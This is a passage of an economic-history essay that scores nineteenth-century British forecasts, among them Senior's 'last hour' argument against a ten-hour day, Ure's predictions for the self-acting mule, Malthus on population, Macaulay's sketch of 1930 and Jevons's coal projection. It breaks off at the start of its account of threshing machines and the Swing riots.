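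The economist Nassau Senior toured the cotton district in the spring of 1837 and wrote to the President of the Board of Trade. In *Letters on the Factory Act*, he judged that relays of children had failed. Only four of the mills he visited used them, for 243 children among 4,800 workers. Leonard Horner, the district's factory inspector, replied in a letter that Senior printed with his own. Horner counted 524 factories using relays among the 1,289 he was responsible for, including many in Yorkshire that Senior had not seen. Manchester employers had little need for relays because children could easily get a certificate saying they were thirteen. Horner thought that at least half of the children with such certificates were younger.

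The commissioners had designed a workable system but underestimated how easily employers could avoid it. Their critics had feared that mills would dismiss all the children under thirteen, but Senior found only four mills that had done so. From 1844 the law cut a child's day to roughly half an adult's, and mills came to usually employ one set of children in the morning and another in the afternoon.

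### Senior's last hour

Senior mainly wanted to prevent a ten-hour day for everyone else. The law then allowed twelve hours on weekdays and nine on Saturday, an average of eleven and a half a day. He imagined a manufacturer with £100,000 of capital, £80,000 of it in the mill and machinery and £20,000 in raw material and wages. The mill made goods worth £115,000 a year.

Senior divided the day into twenty-three half-hours, each producing £5,000 of the annual total. The first twenty replace the £100,000 of capital, and one more pays for wear to the building and machines. The last two, the final hour of the day, yield the net profit of £10,000. Senior concluded that cutting the day by an hour would eliminate the net profit, and that cutting it by an hour and a half would leave the manufacturer unable to pay for the wear.

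The £100,000 that the mill must replace each year makes sense only as running costs, because £80,000 of its capital is in buildings and machinery, which don't need replacing every year. Senior says the other £20,000 turns over in a little more than two months, or about five times a year, so the manufacturer spends £100,000 annually on cotton, coal, flour and wages. But a mill that runs for less time uses less cotton and coal, and spends less on wages if it pays by the piece. Senior held all of this spending constant while he cut the sales.

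The table reworks his example for a ten-hour day, first by his method and then with running costs falling in line with output.

| | 11½ hours | 10 hours, Senior's method | 10 hours, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | £115,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Materials and wages | £100,000 | £100,000 | £86,957 |
| Wear and tear | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Net profit | £10,000 | –£5,000 | £8,043 |

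With the correction, profit falls by a fifth instead of vanishing. This assumes that weekly wages fall with hours. If wages made up a quarter of running costs and the employer kept them at the old level, profit would fall much further, to £4,783.

Senior nearly saw the problem himself. He also claimed that a thirteen-hour day would more than double net profit "by an addition of about 2,600l. to the circulating capital". That sum is three twenty-thirds of £20,000, which is exactly the extra stock of materials and wages that the longer day would need, so he knew that these costs rose with hours. But he counted the addition once, as stock, when the manufacturer would have to spend it five times a year, about £13,000 in all. Profit would have risen by only about a fifth.

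Marx objected in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that a mill that works less also uses less cotton and wears out less machinery, so the manufacturer's costs fall along with his sales. DeLong (2018), in *Senior's 'last hour'*, gives much the same diagnosis and finds the mistake interesting mainly because it was so large and obvious. But not everyone saw it at the time. *The Spectator* passed Senior's analysis on to its readers in June 1837, and Marx pointed out that *The Economist* repeated it in April 1848.

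Part of the argument still holds after the correction. Cotton mills had an unusual amount of money invested in machines, which earned nothing while idle and went out of date in eight or nine years whether they ran or not. For this reason, profit in the corrected example falls by 20 percent when hours fall by only 13 percent.

Senior also assumed that an hour's work would always produce the same amount. Some evidence against this appeared before Parliament shortened the day. Lord Ashley (later Earl of Shaftesbury), who led the ten-hours campaign in Parliament, collected reports from mills that had shortened the day voluntarily and cited them in the Commons to defend his bill. One master could not understand how his men did as much in eleven hours as they had in twelve. A spinner explained that they got more rest at night and that the afternoons were not so long.

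### What people expected of a ten-hour day

Senior predicted that the loss of profit would destroy the industry. He expected manufacturers to raise their prices (by 16 percent, the fine spinners estimated) and customers to buy less. Smaller output would then make each yard cost more, so prices would rise again. Foreign buyers, who took three-quarters of the cotton goods, would be the first to stop buying. He wrote that a ten-hours bill would be "utterly ruinous" and that he could foresee English cotton manufacturing becoming "mere matter of history".

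Politicians tended to talk about wages, and both sides in Parliament expected a shorter day to lower them. Sir James Graham, the Home Secretary, calculated in 1844 that employers would have to cut wages by a seventh because workers would produce a seventh less, and by another twelfth to cover idle machinery, a total of about 23 percent. Ashley was confident that wages would fall by no more than a tenth or a twelfth, and said that workers would accept even a sixth for the sake of their health.

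Many of the workers disagreed. According to Jeans, who took this from the Austrian diplomat Ernst von Plener, they thought shorter hours would reduce output and the resulting scarcity would raise prices and wages. They expected to get twelve hours' pay for ten hours' work, and they expected the unemployed to find jobs.

### After the Ten Hours Act

The Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited women and teenagers to ten hours of work a day. Some employers evaded the limit by starting and stopping people's work at different times, so that inspectors could not tell how long anyone had worked. A court ruled in 1850 that this was legal, and the same year Parliament passed a compromise of ten and a half hours on weekdays and a shorter Saturday. *The Industrial Revolution* notes that employers could still keep children on in relays to help the men after the women had gone home, until an Act of 1853 stopped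 this. These laws never covered men, but men soon worked the same hours.

The 1850 Act was an almost perfect test of Senior's forecast, although people called it a retreat from ten hours. It set a sixty-hour week, or ten hours a day by the measure Senior had used to put the old day at eleven and a half. This was exactly the cut of an hour and a half that he had said would eliminate even gross profit.

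Thomas Ellison, a Liverpool cotton broker, compiled figures for the spinning mills that cover the years before and after. The last two periods both fall around good years for trade, so the comparison does not merely reflect a recovery from the slump of 1847–48.

| | 1829–31 | 1844–46 | 1859–61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarn spun per year (million lb) | 217 | 523 | 910 |
| Workers in spinning mills | 140,000 | 190,000 | 248,000 |
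| Yarn per worker (lb) | 1,546 | 2,754 | 3,671 |
| Average yearly earnings | £27 6s. | £28 12s. | £32 10s. |

Output rose by 74 percent after the mid-1840s, employment by 31 percent and money earnings by 14 percent. The number of mills in Lancashire grew by 4 percent between 1839 and 1850, by 19 percent in the next six years and by 33 percent in the six after that. Jeans also shows cotton exports doubling between 1850 and 1860. She labels them yarn but gives them in yards, so they must be cloth. Schulze-Gaevernitz found in *The Cotton Trade in England and on the Continent* that weavers' piece rates fell while their weekly earnings rose, because each weaver produced so much more cloth.

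Profits are harder to trace. Jeans relied on factory inspectors, who reported that few employers wanted the old system back, though the inspectors had an interest in saying so. The new mills are better evidence, since investors would probably not have built them so fast in a trade that had become unprofitable. The mills did suffer a catastrophe in the 1860s, but the American Civil War caused it by cutting off their cotton.

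The Act may still have held the industry back somewhat. Free trade opened foreign markets in the same years, and Jeans thinks it did far more for the industry than factory law. Raw cotton was also somewhat cheaper in the 1850s than when Senior wrote, although more expensive than in 1848. Growth in yarn output slowed from about 6 percent a year in the fifteen years before 1845 to under 4 percent a year in the fifteen years after.

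Jeans took from the inspectors the claim that shorter hours raised production by forcing employers to install better machines, and Horner came to believe something similar. On Ellison's figures, yarn per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year before 1845 and 1.9 percent after. Even allowing for the shorter week, yarn per hour grew by about 2.9 percent a year after 1845, so there is no sign of a burst of invention. It is safer to conclude that mills had been getting more productive for decades and kept doing so, which easily made up for the lost hours.

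In 1874 the economist and MP Henry Fawcett asked why manufacturers needed a law if shorter hours were good for them. Jeans replied, following the American economist Francis Walker, that haste and rivalry often blind employers to their own interests. That may be so, but the corrected arithmetic suggests a simpler reason. An owner who cut his hours alone would probably have lost a fifth of his profit to competitors who didn't, whereas an industry that cut them together could recover some of that loss through higher prices.

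Workers got their shorter day partly by working harder. An MP told the Commons in 1863 that one weaver now minded three or even four looms without help, whereas one weaver with two helpers had once minded two. Mill owners replied that the new machines took less effort. Jeans did not think anyone could weigh the two claims against each other, and nobody measured fatigue.

Senior made a smaller forecast that also failed. He "firmly" believed that many of the better manufacturers would leave Britain if inspectors' assistants could enter any part of a mill. He had met one manufacturer who was preparing to move to the Tyrol. The Act of 1844 gave the assistants that right, and no exodus followed. Martin observes in *Leonard Horner* that the early inspectors did not ruin the economy, despite their opponents' gloomy predictions.

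### Andrew Ure and the self-acting mule

On his tour Senior repeatedly came across the self-acting spinning mule, which people called "the Cast Iron Spinner". A mule's carriage held hundreds of spindles and rolled out about five feet to stretch and twist the thread, then rolled back to wind it up. By the 1820s steam drove the outward run, but a spinner had to push the carriage back and control the winding by hand, which took strength and long practice. The men who could do it earned high wages and could stop a whole mill by striking. After a strike in the mid-1820s, employers asked the Manchester engineer Richard Roberts to build a fully automatic mule, and he had a working one by 1830.

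In *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who admired the factory system, predicted that self-acting mules would let an employer discharge "the greater part of the men spinners" and keep adolescents and children. According to the website History of Information, he thought a major virtue of factories was that they removed human skill from production, except in supervising machines. One mill owner near Stockport expected to save £50 a week by dismissing nearly forty men who earned about 25s. each. Ure also expected the machine to end the spinners' strikes, writing that science in the service of capital would always teach "the refractory hand of labour" to be docile.

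For about ten years his forecast looked nearly right. Spinners lost major strikes in Preston and Glasgow in 1836–37, employers gave each man more spindles to work, and many spinners lost their jobs. But most of the workers on the new mules in Lancashire were still men. They were now called minders, and each had several younger assistants, called piecers, who mended broken threads. Senior had estimated that the whole kingdom had no more than 12,000 to 15,000 mule spinners and that the number was falling. By about 1890 the spinners' union alone had more than 15,000 members and was among the strongest in the country. In 1906 a minder earned about 40s. a week, more than twice as much as his senior piecer.

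Ure was right that each pound of yarn would need much less of a spinner's time. Jeans reports that in 1841 a spinner and three piecers looked after 300 to 400 spindles. Thirty years later a spinner and five piecers looked after 2,200 and made seven times as much yarn. Spinners kept their jobs because the trade was making so much more yarn, but that doesn't explain why the person in charge of the spindles was still a well-paid man.

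Historians have given two main answers. Mary Freifeld argued in the 1980s that the machine was less automatic than Ure supposed. The minder had to keep adjusting the winding as the yarn built up on the spindle, and to allow for differences in the cotton and the weather. Men had kept women out of mule spinning for years, so few women had the experience to take over. William Lazonick, writing in 1979, put more weight on management. The minder recruited his piecers, supervised them and paid them out of his own piece-rate earnings, which saved the mill the cost of a foreman. Lancashire's many small firms competed too fiercely to unite against the spinners, and once the union had negotiated district wage lists, the arrangement was hard to undo.

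Both are probably partly right. Glasgow gives some support to Lazonick, because employers there broke the union in 1837 and later put women on self-acting mules, which they could hardly have done if newcomers could not learn the remaining skill. American employers eventually came much closer to what Ure had promised, but with a different machine, the ring frame, which spun continuously and which women and children could tend with little training.

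### Babbage's pin factory

Three years before Ure, the mathematician Charles Babbage published a more careful account of what happens to skill. *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) set out what he had learned from years of visiting workshops to find out how to build his calculating engine.

Adam Smith had explained that dividing work makes people faster at each part of it. Babbage added that it also saves on wages. If one person makes a whole article, the employer has to pay for the skill that the hardest step requires, even while that person is doing the easy ones. An employer who divides the work "can purchase exactly that precise quantity" of skill and strength that each step needs. His example was a pin factory with ten workers, whose pay ranged from 4½d. a day for a child to 6s. for the person who tinned the pins. He calculated that the pins would have cost three and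 three-quarter times as much if one person able to do every step had made them alone.

Babbage's principle implies that employers will separate skilled work from unskilled work and pay a high wage only for the skilled work, not that skill will disappear. That is a fair description of a minder and five piecers. Ure saw a machine take over the hardest part of a man's job and assumed that the rest was easy. Babbage's method would have required him to list the remaining tasks and ask who could do them. But he still could not have used it to predict that a union could preserve the skilled man's wage after the machine had replaced part of his skill, because Babbage took wages as given.

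### Scores and loyalties

The forecasts about a ten-hour day are conditional, so the thirty years start in 1850, when the law took effect properly.

| Forecast | Judged at | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage, 1832: divided work lets employers pay for skill only where they need it | 1862 | right | not scorable | not scorable | right |
| Factory commission, 1833: two sets of children can cover an adult's day | 1863 | right | not scorable | not scorable | right |
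| Ure, 1835: the self-acting mule will replace most male spinners with the young | 1865 | wrong | wrong | not scorable | partly right |
| Senior, 1837: a ten-hour day will ruin the cotton industry | 1880 | wrong | wrong | not scorable | wrong |
| Graham, 1844: wages will fall by about 23 percent | 1880 | wrong | wrong | not scorable | wrong |
| Ashley, 1844: wages will fall by no more than a tenth | 1880 | wrong | partly right | not scorable | partly right |
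| Mill workers, 1830s and 1840s: twelve hours' pay for ten hours' work | 1880 | right | right | not scorable | wrong |

Ure would have earned "partly right" for direction if the date had been 1845. Ashley gets partial credit for size because he forecast a maximum fall in wages, and wages rose instead. The workers' forecast of pay was the most accurate, but their reasoning was the worst because they expected output to fall. A forecast of unchanged weekly wages would have been more accurate than Graham's or Ashley's, and a forecast that cotton would keep growing would have been more accurate than Senior's.

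Senior's reliance on manufacturers for his figures may help explain his failure. Horner told him that men in trade always try "to show for how little they work". Toms and Shepherd found signs of this bias when they compared Greg's evidence to the 1833 commission with his firm's own accounts. The discrepancies were substantial, and all of them made profits look low and fixed costs high. But some mill owners sided with the reformers, and *Accounting and social conflict* (Toms and Shepherd, 2017) shows that each side chose assumptions about costs that suited its case. It also shows that an owner's position depended partly on which kind of spinning machine he used.

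But the forecast of ruin came from Senior's method rather than the manufacturers' figures. Horner thought the true rate of net profit was nearer 15 percent than 10. At 15 percent, Senior's method attributes the profit to the last hour and twenty-six minutes, so a ten-hour day still eliminates it. With the right method, a mill remains viable even at the manufacturers' 10 percent. Senior's hosts more likely affected how hard he looked for a mistake in an argument they all found convincing.

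Horner's forecast is hard to explain by loyalty to mill owners. He prosecuted them, distrusted their accounts and spent twenty-six years enforcing the law against them, yet in 1837 he agreed with Senior that a ten-hour day would have "the most fatal consequences". He later admitted that he had underestimated how much more both machines and people could do in an hour. Ure's forecast is easier to explain, because he wrote what employers hoped the new mule would do, took one owner's estimate of savings as evidence, and seems not to have asked the spinners what their work involved.

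The manufacturers changed their position on factory hours when their interests changed. By 1891, Jeans notes, they were pressing for shorter hours in India, where mills had begun to compete with their own.

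## Forecasts of long-run growth and its limits, 1798–1865

The cotton industry kept growing despite every forecast of its ruin, but many well-informed people doubted that a whole country could keep growing like that. They expected Britain to run short of land, or later of cheap coal, and this worried them more than machines did. They thought that once such a shortage came, no amount of invention would keep wages, profits and population rising.

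### Why the economists expected growth to stop

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo explained production in terms of land, labour and capital. Labour and capital can grow, but the supply of land is fixed, so as population rises, farmers have to plough poorer fields or work the good ones harder. Either way, each additional labourer adds less food than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns.

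An invented example shows how this could stop growth. Suppose that on the worst land in use a labourer grows ten sacks of wheat a year and earns six, just enough to feed his family. The farmer keeps the other four as profit. Population then grows, and farmers move on to land where the same labourer grows only seven sacks. He still needs six, so the farmer keeps one. Farmers on the better land also keep only one, because they compete for that land until the landlord can charge the other three sacks as rent. With so little profit anywhere, few people invest, and the demand for labour stops growing.

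Economists used the term "stationary state" for an economy that had stopped growing. Smith thought that wages and profits would probably both be very low in a country that had grown as rich as its soil, climate and location allowed. Ricardo thought the condition would be "rendered permanent by the laws of nature".

The historian E. A. Wrigley, who quotes both men in an article for VoxEU, thinks they described the economies they knew from history very well. He calls these economies organic because they depended on plants and animals for nearly everything. Land supplied food, wool, leather and timber, as well as most of the energy, through food and fodder for muscle power and firewood for heat. Smelting iron required charcoal, and producing Britain's mid-nineteenth-century output that way would have taken enough woodland to cover the whole island.

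Coal removed this constraint because it is the remains of plants that grew over millions of years. Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales show how the sources of energy changed. (Wind and water supplied the small remainder.)

| | 1561–70 | 1700–09 | 1800–09 | 1850–59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used per year (terajoules) | 65,130 | 168,940 | 517,080 | 1,835,300 |
| From people and draught animals | 55% | 36% | 15% | 6% |
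| From firewood | 33% | 13% | 4% | 0.1% |
| From coal | 11% | 50% | 79% | 92% |

Coal already supplied about four-fifths of England's energy when Malthus and Ricardo were writing, so the country had largely left the organic economy they described. They had some excuse for missing this, because coal provided plenty of heat but little motion until steam engines spread.

Wrigley's account of coal explains iron and power better than it explains food. Britain made up for its shortage of farmland largely by selling manufactures and buying food abroad, and by 1914 it imported about four-fifths of its wheat. Ricardo had wanted Parliament to admit foreign grain partly to ease this shortage, so he saw at least one way to postpone the limit it set on growth.

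In *The classical economists* (2016), a chapter of his book on England's path to sustained growth, Wrigley writes that these economists saw no reason to expect most people to be better off after a period of expansion than before it. But average real wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900.

Some versions of the argument cannot be tested. Engerman quotes the economist Thomas Chalmers, who held that "every country has its limits" but added that a country might reach them only in the indefinitely distant future, or never.

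### Malthus's changing date

Malthus is more useful here because he gave dates. In 1798 he argued that an unchecked population would double every twenty-five years, while food could at best grow by a fixed amount in each period. After a century there would be sixteen times as many people and five times as much food. Since that much food could not support that many people, he reasoned, something had to hold population back, either early deaths, which he called the positive check, or late marriages and fewer births, which he called the preventive check.

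In 1803 Malthus predicted that food shortages would slow Britain's growth in three or four decades, and he left this forecast unchanged in his 1817 edition. After the 1821 census he moved the slowdown a century away. Engerman takes these dates from Hollander (1990), *Malthus's Vision of the Population Problem in the Essay on Population*.

Malthus expected population growth to slow in a rich and crowded country, but the censuses gave him good reason to reconsider. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, he kept a chapter he had written in 1802, just after the first census, and added his responses to the next two. The first census implied that the population would double in about 83 years. Malthus warned that anyone who projected the current balance of births and deaths for another hundred years would probably make "a very gross error", because resources could not keep growing fast enough.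 But the 1811 census implied a doubling in under 55 years, and the 1821 census, by his own corrected figures, implied one in 48.

Malthus did not regard this as evidence against his theory. He wrote that demand for labour and the means of feeding people had both grown quickly and that population had kept up, which was "a striking illustration of the principle of population". This is a fair reading of his theory, but it shows how little the theory ruled out. He could explain fast growth by saying that resources were expanding and slow growth by saying that they were not, so he could be proved wrong only about the date.

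Malthus's first date fell between 1833 and 1843. According to HET Website's *The Population Debates*, Britain's population grew by about 1.2 percent a year in the 1790s, 1.7 percent between 1811 and 1821, and 1.2 percent in the 1830s. Growth had slowed from its peak, but only to its 1790s rate, so a forecast of "no change" made in 1803 would have been right about the 1830s. Average real wages were also rising by then, which is hard to reconcile with a population pressing harder on its food supply.

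The second date was more accurate. Great Britain's population grew by less than half a percent a year between the censuses of 1921 and 1931, so growth had slowed sharply about a century after Malthus made the forecast. Couples had begun to have smaller families in the 1870s, just as imported grain was making bread cheaper, so food shortage was not the cause.

Ireland fits Malthus's theory better. Its population had passed eight million when blight destroyed the potato crop in the 1840s, and about a million people died in the famine that followed. The HET Website presents the famine as a positive check. Still, Malthus's arithmetic did not include plant disease or the government's poor response, and together these did much to turn dependence on one crop into a catastrophe.

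### Macaulay and the ghost of Thomas More

In 1829 the Poet Laureate, Robert Southey, published a book of conversations between himself and the ghost of Sir Thomas More. Southey thought the English had been happiest in the generation before the Reformation. He argued that manufacturing concentrated wealth instead of spreading it, and that great capitalists ate up smaller ones "like pikes in a fish-pond". The country seemed to him to be heading for destruction, and he relied on God's mercy to save it.

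In *Southey's Colloquies on Society*, a review published in January 1830, Macaulay replied with a sketch of Britain a hundred years later. He introduced it as what he would say "if we were to prophesy". Because he names 1930, that year replaces the usual 1914 limit. The table compares each part of the sketch with rounded figures from censuses, government returns and historians' estimates.

| Macaulay's sketch of 1930 | What happened | Grade |
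|---|---|---|
| Fifty million people in "these islands" | About 49 million in Great Britain and Ireland | right |
| People better fed, clad and lodged than in 1830 | Real wages more than doubled; life expectancy rose from about 41 in 1841 to about 60 | right |
| Sussex and Huntingdonshire wealthier than the richest parts of the West Riding in 1830 | No good county figures; national output per head roughly tripled | probably right |
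| Farming as rich as a flower-garden to the tops of Ben Nevis and Helvellyn | Nobody farmed the summits, and arable land in England and Wales shrank by about a third after the 1870s | wrong |
| Machines built on undiscovered principles in every house | About a third of homes had electricity | partly right |
| No highways but railways, no travel except by steam | More than two million motor vehicles on the roads | wrong |
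| The debt of 1830 a trifle, easily paid off in a year or two | That debt was about £800 million, close to one year's government revenue in 1930 | right |

Macaulay's population figure is the most impressive. Great Britain and Ireland had about 24 million people in 1831. If their population had kept growing at Britain's 1820s rate of 1.5 percent a year, it would have passed 100 million by 1930. Macaulay was partly lucky, since Ireland's population nearly halved over the century. If by "these islands" he meant only Great Britain, his figure was about five million too high.

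His prediction about household machines was bold but vague. Michael Faraday discovered the principle behind electric generators in 1831, the year after the review appeared, and factory-made electrical goods reached ordinary homes within the century. "Every house" was too strong, although electricity reached most of the remaining homes within another generation.

His worst forecasts extended something new or fashionable to its limit. Farmers had ploughed hillsides when grain was expensive during the Napoleonic Wars, so he imagined ploughs on mountain tops, but cheap foreign grain later led farmers to stop cultivating the higher land. Writing before the first steam railway between two large cities, Liverpool and Manchester, had opened, he correctly predicted that steam would transform travel. His forecast would have looked much better in 1900, when motor cars were still rare, but he did not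 consider that something might replace steam.

Living conditions improved, but not everyone's were good. In 1930 enough slums remained that Parliament passed an Act to clear them.

Macaulay was right that "our debt", meaning the debt of 1830, would look small. But Britain owed about £7,500 million in 1930, mostly because of the First World War, so anyone who took him to mean that the country would have no serious debt would have been badly misled.

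### How good was his argument?

After this sketch Macaulay wrote "We prophesy nothing", so it is hard to say whether the sketch counts as a forecast. He attached no probability to it and could have disowned any detail. He did commit himself to a more general claim, that there was no good reason to expect decline.

He supported the claim by asking readers to imagine telling the Parliament that met after the crash of 1720 what Britain would be like in 1830. Stage-coaches would travel from London to York in twenty-four hours, London would double in size while its death rate halved, and a year's government revenue would equal the whole national debt of 1720. He thought members would have believed this no more than they believed *Gulliver's Travels*. He argued that people assume the conditions they are used to are permanent, even when they know how much has already changed.

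Macaulay then listed earlier predictions of ruin that had proved wrong. In 1640 critics said that taxes of a million pounds a year would impoverish the country, and in 1660 that two million would ruin it. Jonathan Swift despaired at a debt of fifty million, and the statesmen of 1783 at one of 240 million. Each time the country had grown richer. Macaulay asked why, "when we see nothing but improvement behind us", anyone should expect only deterioration ahead.

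This is good evidence against alarms about debt, but much weaker evidence against Malthus or Ricardo, because an economy can outgrow a money debt and still run out of good land. Macaulay's only account of where the additional food would come from was his prediction that mountains would be farmed, which was wrong. He also chose the alarms himself. A fair test would include warnings that came true, and he admitted that Rome and sixteenth-century Italy had suffered real collapses.

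Macaulay's phrase "nothing but improvement" also overstated the gains of the recent past. On Allen's figures, real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830. Macaulay's evidence mostly concerned national wealth and comparisons with the sixteenth century, so nearly all of it was compatible with a weaver in 1830 being poorer than his father.

But Macaulay forecast living standards correctly by extending a long trend, while the classical economists reached the wrong conclusion from a careful theory. He wrote the review to argue for low public spending and a government that kept out of trade. He deserves less credit for that argument, since by 1930 the state was schooling, insuring and housing a large part of the population.

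A century later, in December 1930, the North Carolina newspaper The Chatham Record reprinted the passage under the headline *Cheer up! Our best times are still ahead of us!* It got the idea from Harriman National, a New York bank that was circulating Macaulay to reassure people during the Depression. The bank failed in 1933, an example of how a trend over a hundred years can be a sound guide to the next hundred but useless for predicting the next three.

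### Mill's stationary state

John Stuart Mill accepted the classical argument in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) but disliked its gloom. He thought profits in a rich country were always within a "hand's breadth" of the level at which people would stop investing. In his view, better machines, cheap imported food and the export of capital kept profits above that level, and without them the country would soon reach the stationary state.

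Mill thought an end to the growth of population and capital might be a considerable improvement. Knowledge, morals and the art of living could still advance, and inventions could shorten work instead of supporting more people who worked as long as before. He wrote that it was questionable whether all the mechanical inventions made so far had "lightened the day's toil of any human being".

That sentence is about the past, so it can be checked but not graded as a forecast. Humphries and Weisdorf's evidence that the working year had lengthened supports it quite well. The phrase "any human being" is too strong, because a machine that pumps water or lifts coal spares somebody the effort.

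Events after 1848 went against the idea that toil would lighten mainly once growth had stopped. Working hours fell in the 1870s, while output per worker and population were still growing. Mill's claim that the stationary state was approaching is harder to fault, because he made it conditional on the failure of forces that in fact continued. It therefore cannot be scored as right or wrong, though it suggested to investors and politicians that the end of growth was closer than it was.

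### What Jevons projected about coal

By the 1860s Britain's growth depended on coal as well as farmland. The economist William Stanley Jevons applied the old argument about limits to growth to mining. In a passage quoted by The Victorian Web, he contrasted a farm, which can yield a crop every year, with a mine, which cannot replace what is taken from it.

Jevons, in *The Coal Question* (1865), started from the 83.6 million tons of coal that Britain mined in 1861. Output had been growing by about 3.5 percent a year, so he calculated what it would become if this continued:

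coal in a given year = 83.6 million tons × 1.035^(years since 1861)

Jevons calculated that if growth continued at the same rate, Britain would use 2,607 million tons of coal in 1961, about thirty-one times the 1861 figure. The total from 1861 to 1970 would be over 100,000 million tons, but the geologist Edward Hull estimated that Britain had only 83,000 million within 4,000 feet of the surface. Jevons concluded that growth at this rate could not last and that the check to the country's progress "must become perceptible within a century".

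He thought the exact size of the reserves mattered little. If consumption grew 3.5 percent a year, 83,000 million tons of coal would last 104 years. Another 50 percent would add less than twelve years, because the country would by then be burning coal so fast.

In the preface to the second edition of *The Coal Question*, Jevons called Britain's coal mines "literally inexhaustible" and said that the danger was expensive fuel. He predicted that miners would have to dig deeper, which would raise costs and allow countries with coal nearer the surface to undercut British industry.

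The next table compares his projection with actual output from NBER's *Coal Production for United Kingdom*, a series from an American economic research institute.

| Year | Projection (million tons) | Actual output (million tons) | Projection too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 117.9 | 117.4 | 0.4% |
| 1881 | 166.3 | 154.2 | 8% |
| 1891 | 234.7 | 185.5 | 27% |
| 1901 | 331.0 | 219.0 | 51% |
| 1911 | 466.9 | 271.9 | 72% |

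Jevons drew up his table to show what could not happen, as A. W. Flux, who edited the 1906 edition, pointed out. *The Spectator* was therefore mistaken when, in December 1872, it celebrated the table's near-perfect match for 1871 as an example of "the power of scientific prediction". Two royal commissions on coal, appointed in 1866 and 1901, were also mistaken when they treated the table as a prophecy and used its growing errors to discredit him.

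Few forecasts of the period were as accurate about both size and date as one Jevons made tentatively in 1865. He supposed that progress might stop within half a century, by which time coal consumption would probably be three or four times as high. Output peaked in 1913, forty-eight years later, at 287 million tons, 3.1 times the 1864 figure.

### The right date and the wrong cause

The slowdown came sooner than Jevons had said it must. Flux calculated that Britain's average coal output grew by 3.9 percent a year from 1855–64 to 1865–74, then by 2.6 percent over the next decade and 1.8 percent over the one after that. The United States passed Britain in coal output in 1899. By 1903 it mined 319 million tons to Britain's 230 million, according to UNBC's *Quotes, data and comments*, and Germany had reached 160 million. Engerman considers Jevons close on timing because Britain was losing its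 industrial lead in the same decades.

Expensive coal does not explain the slowdown. Britain exported about a third of its record output in 1913, counting fuel for ships, and a country short of coal would not have exported so much. Flux also noticed that growth in coal output had slowed in neighbouring countries after about 1865. He suggested that growth had been unusually fast while steam engines were first spreading through industry and transport. On this view, the slowdown was partly the end of a one-off change and was weak evidence about the state of the mines.

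Jevons's formula gives about 2,050 million tons of coal for 1954, but the UK government's *Coal 2013* puts deep-mined output that year at 217 million tonnes. By 2025 British output had fallen to 120,000 tonnes, according to the UK government's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026), because there was little demand for coal. Jevons also called the idea of Britain importing its coal "a commercial impossibility and absurdity", but Our World in Data reports that Britain has imported more coal than it has mined since 2001.

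Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* identifies Jevons's chief mistake as treating coal and industrial energy as the same thing, which left out oil and hydroelectric power. This is mostly fair, but Jevons had devoted a chapter to possible substitutes. He argued that Britain's advantage lay in coal, so a new source of power would not necessarily restore its lead. Flux thought that the growth of hydroelectricity in other countries illustrated this well, since Britain had few suitable rivers. Jevons's argument holds up for Britain's rank among nations, but it does not justify expecting an end to British prosperity, because a country can fall behind its rivals and still get richer.

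Charles Babbage had taken a different view of substitutes thirty years earlier. Engerman quotes a passage from the 1835 edition of Babbage's book on machinery, in which he accepted that the world's coal mines might eventually run out. But he expected coal to become more expensive first, and thought people would probably find other sources of heat well before the mines were empty, perhaps using the power of the sea. By 1914 engineers were burning oil in ships and drawing electricity from waterfalls. Babbage was right to allow for inventions he could not describe, but wrong about what would drive the change. Oil succeeded mainly because it was more convenient than coal, and power from the sea is still marginal.

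Critics in the 1860s made a similar point less carefully. The Spectator's *A coalowner on coal* (2019) reprints a June 1866 article about the alarm over coal, which Mill shared. The writer agreed that politicians should think about their grandchildren, but said nobody sensible would legislate for a thousand years ahead, because nobody could foresee the circumstances. This was a weak answer to a warning about the next century.

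In 1915, Jevons's son, H. Stanley Jevons, defended his father's reasoning but thought the trouble might be nearly 200 years away, because surveyors had found far more coal than anyone had expected. Malthus had also kept his theory and moved his date, and neither man could live long enough to see his new date tested.

### Grades

Like Macaulay, Malthus in the 1820s and Jevons named periods that end after 1914, so the table uses their own dates.

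| Forecast | Judged at | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Ricardo: expansion will leave most people no better off | 1914 | wrong | not scorable | not scorable | partly right |
| Malthus, 1803: population growth will slow in three or four decades | 1833–43 | partly right | not scorable | partly right | wrong |
| Malthus, 1820s: it will slow in about a century | 1920s | right | not scorable | right | wrong |
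| Macaulay, 1830: Britain will be much richer in a century | 1930 | right | right | right | partly right |
| Babbage, 1835: substitutes will arrive long before coal runs out | 1914 | right | not scorable | right | partly right |
| Jevons, 1865: a check to progress within a century | 1965 | right | partly right | right | wrong |

Smith and Ricardo get partial credit for mechanism because diminishing returns limited earlier economies. Judged in 1914, Malthus's later forecast would have earned only "partly right" for direction because the population was still growing by about 1 percent a year. Jevons's grades would have been the same in 1914, although his grade for size is based on his remark about consumption rather than his projection.

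Macaulay's general forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change, but no more accurate than extending the trend, which was essentially his method. For population and coal, extending the trend would have been very inaccurate. It would have put more than twice as many people in Britain and Ireland in 1930 as actually lived there, and the projection for coal was 72 percent too high within fifty years. Malthus and Jevons correctly argued that growth at those rates had to slow, but they wrongly assumed that prosperity would have to slow with it.

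## Forecasts of impoverishment and revolution, 1829–1867

In January 1830, Macaulay told his readers to expect a richer century. Seven months later, farm labourers began attacking threshing machines in the largest wave of unrest in English history. Over the next four decades, several well-known writers predicted that machinery would impoverish most people, that the poor would rise against the rich, or both. This section begins with the labourers' riots because economists have estimated how much machines contributed to them.

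### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from the rest of the plant. Labourers did it by hand in barns through the winter and earned up to half their winter income from it. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought many more after 1810, as prices fell and the machines became more reliable. A horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of five, and a water-driven one the work of ten.

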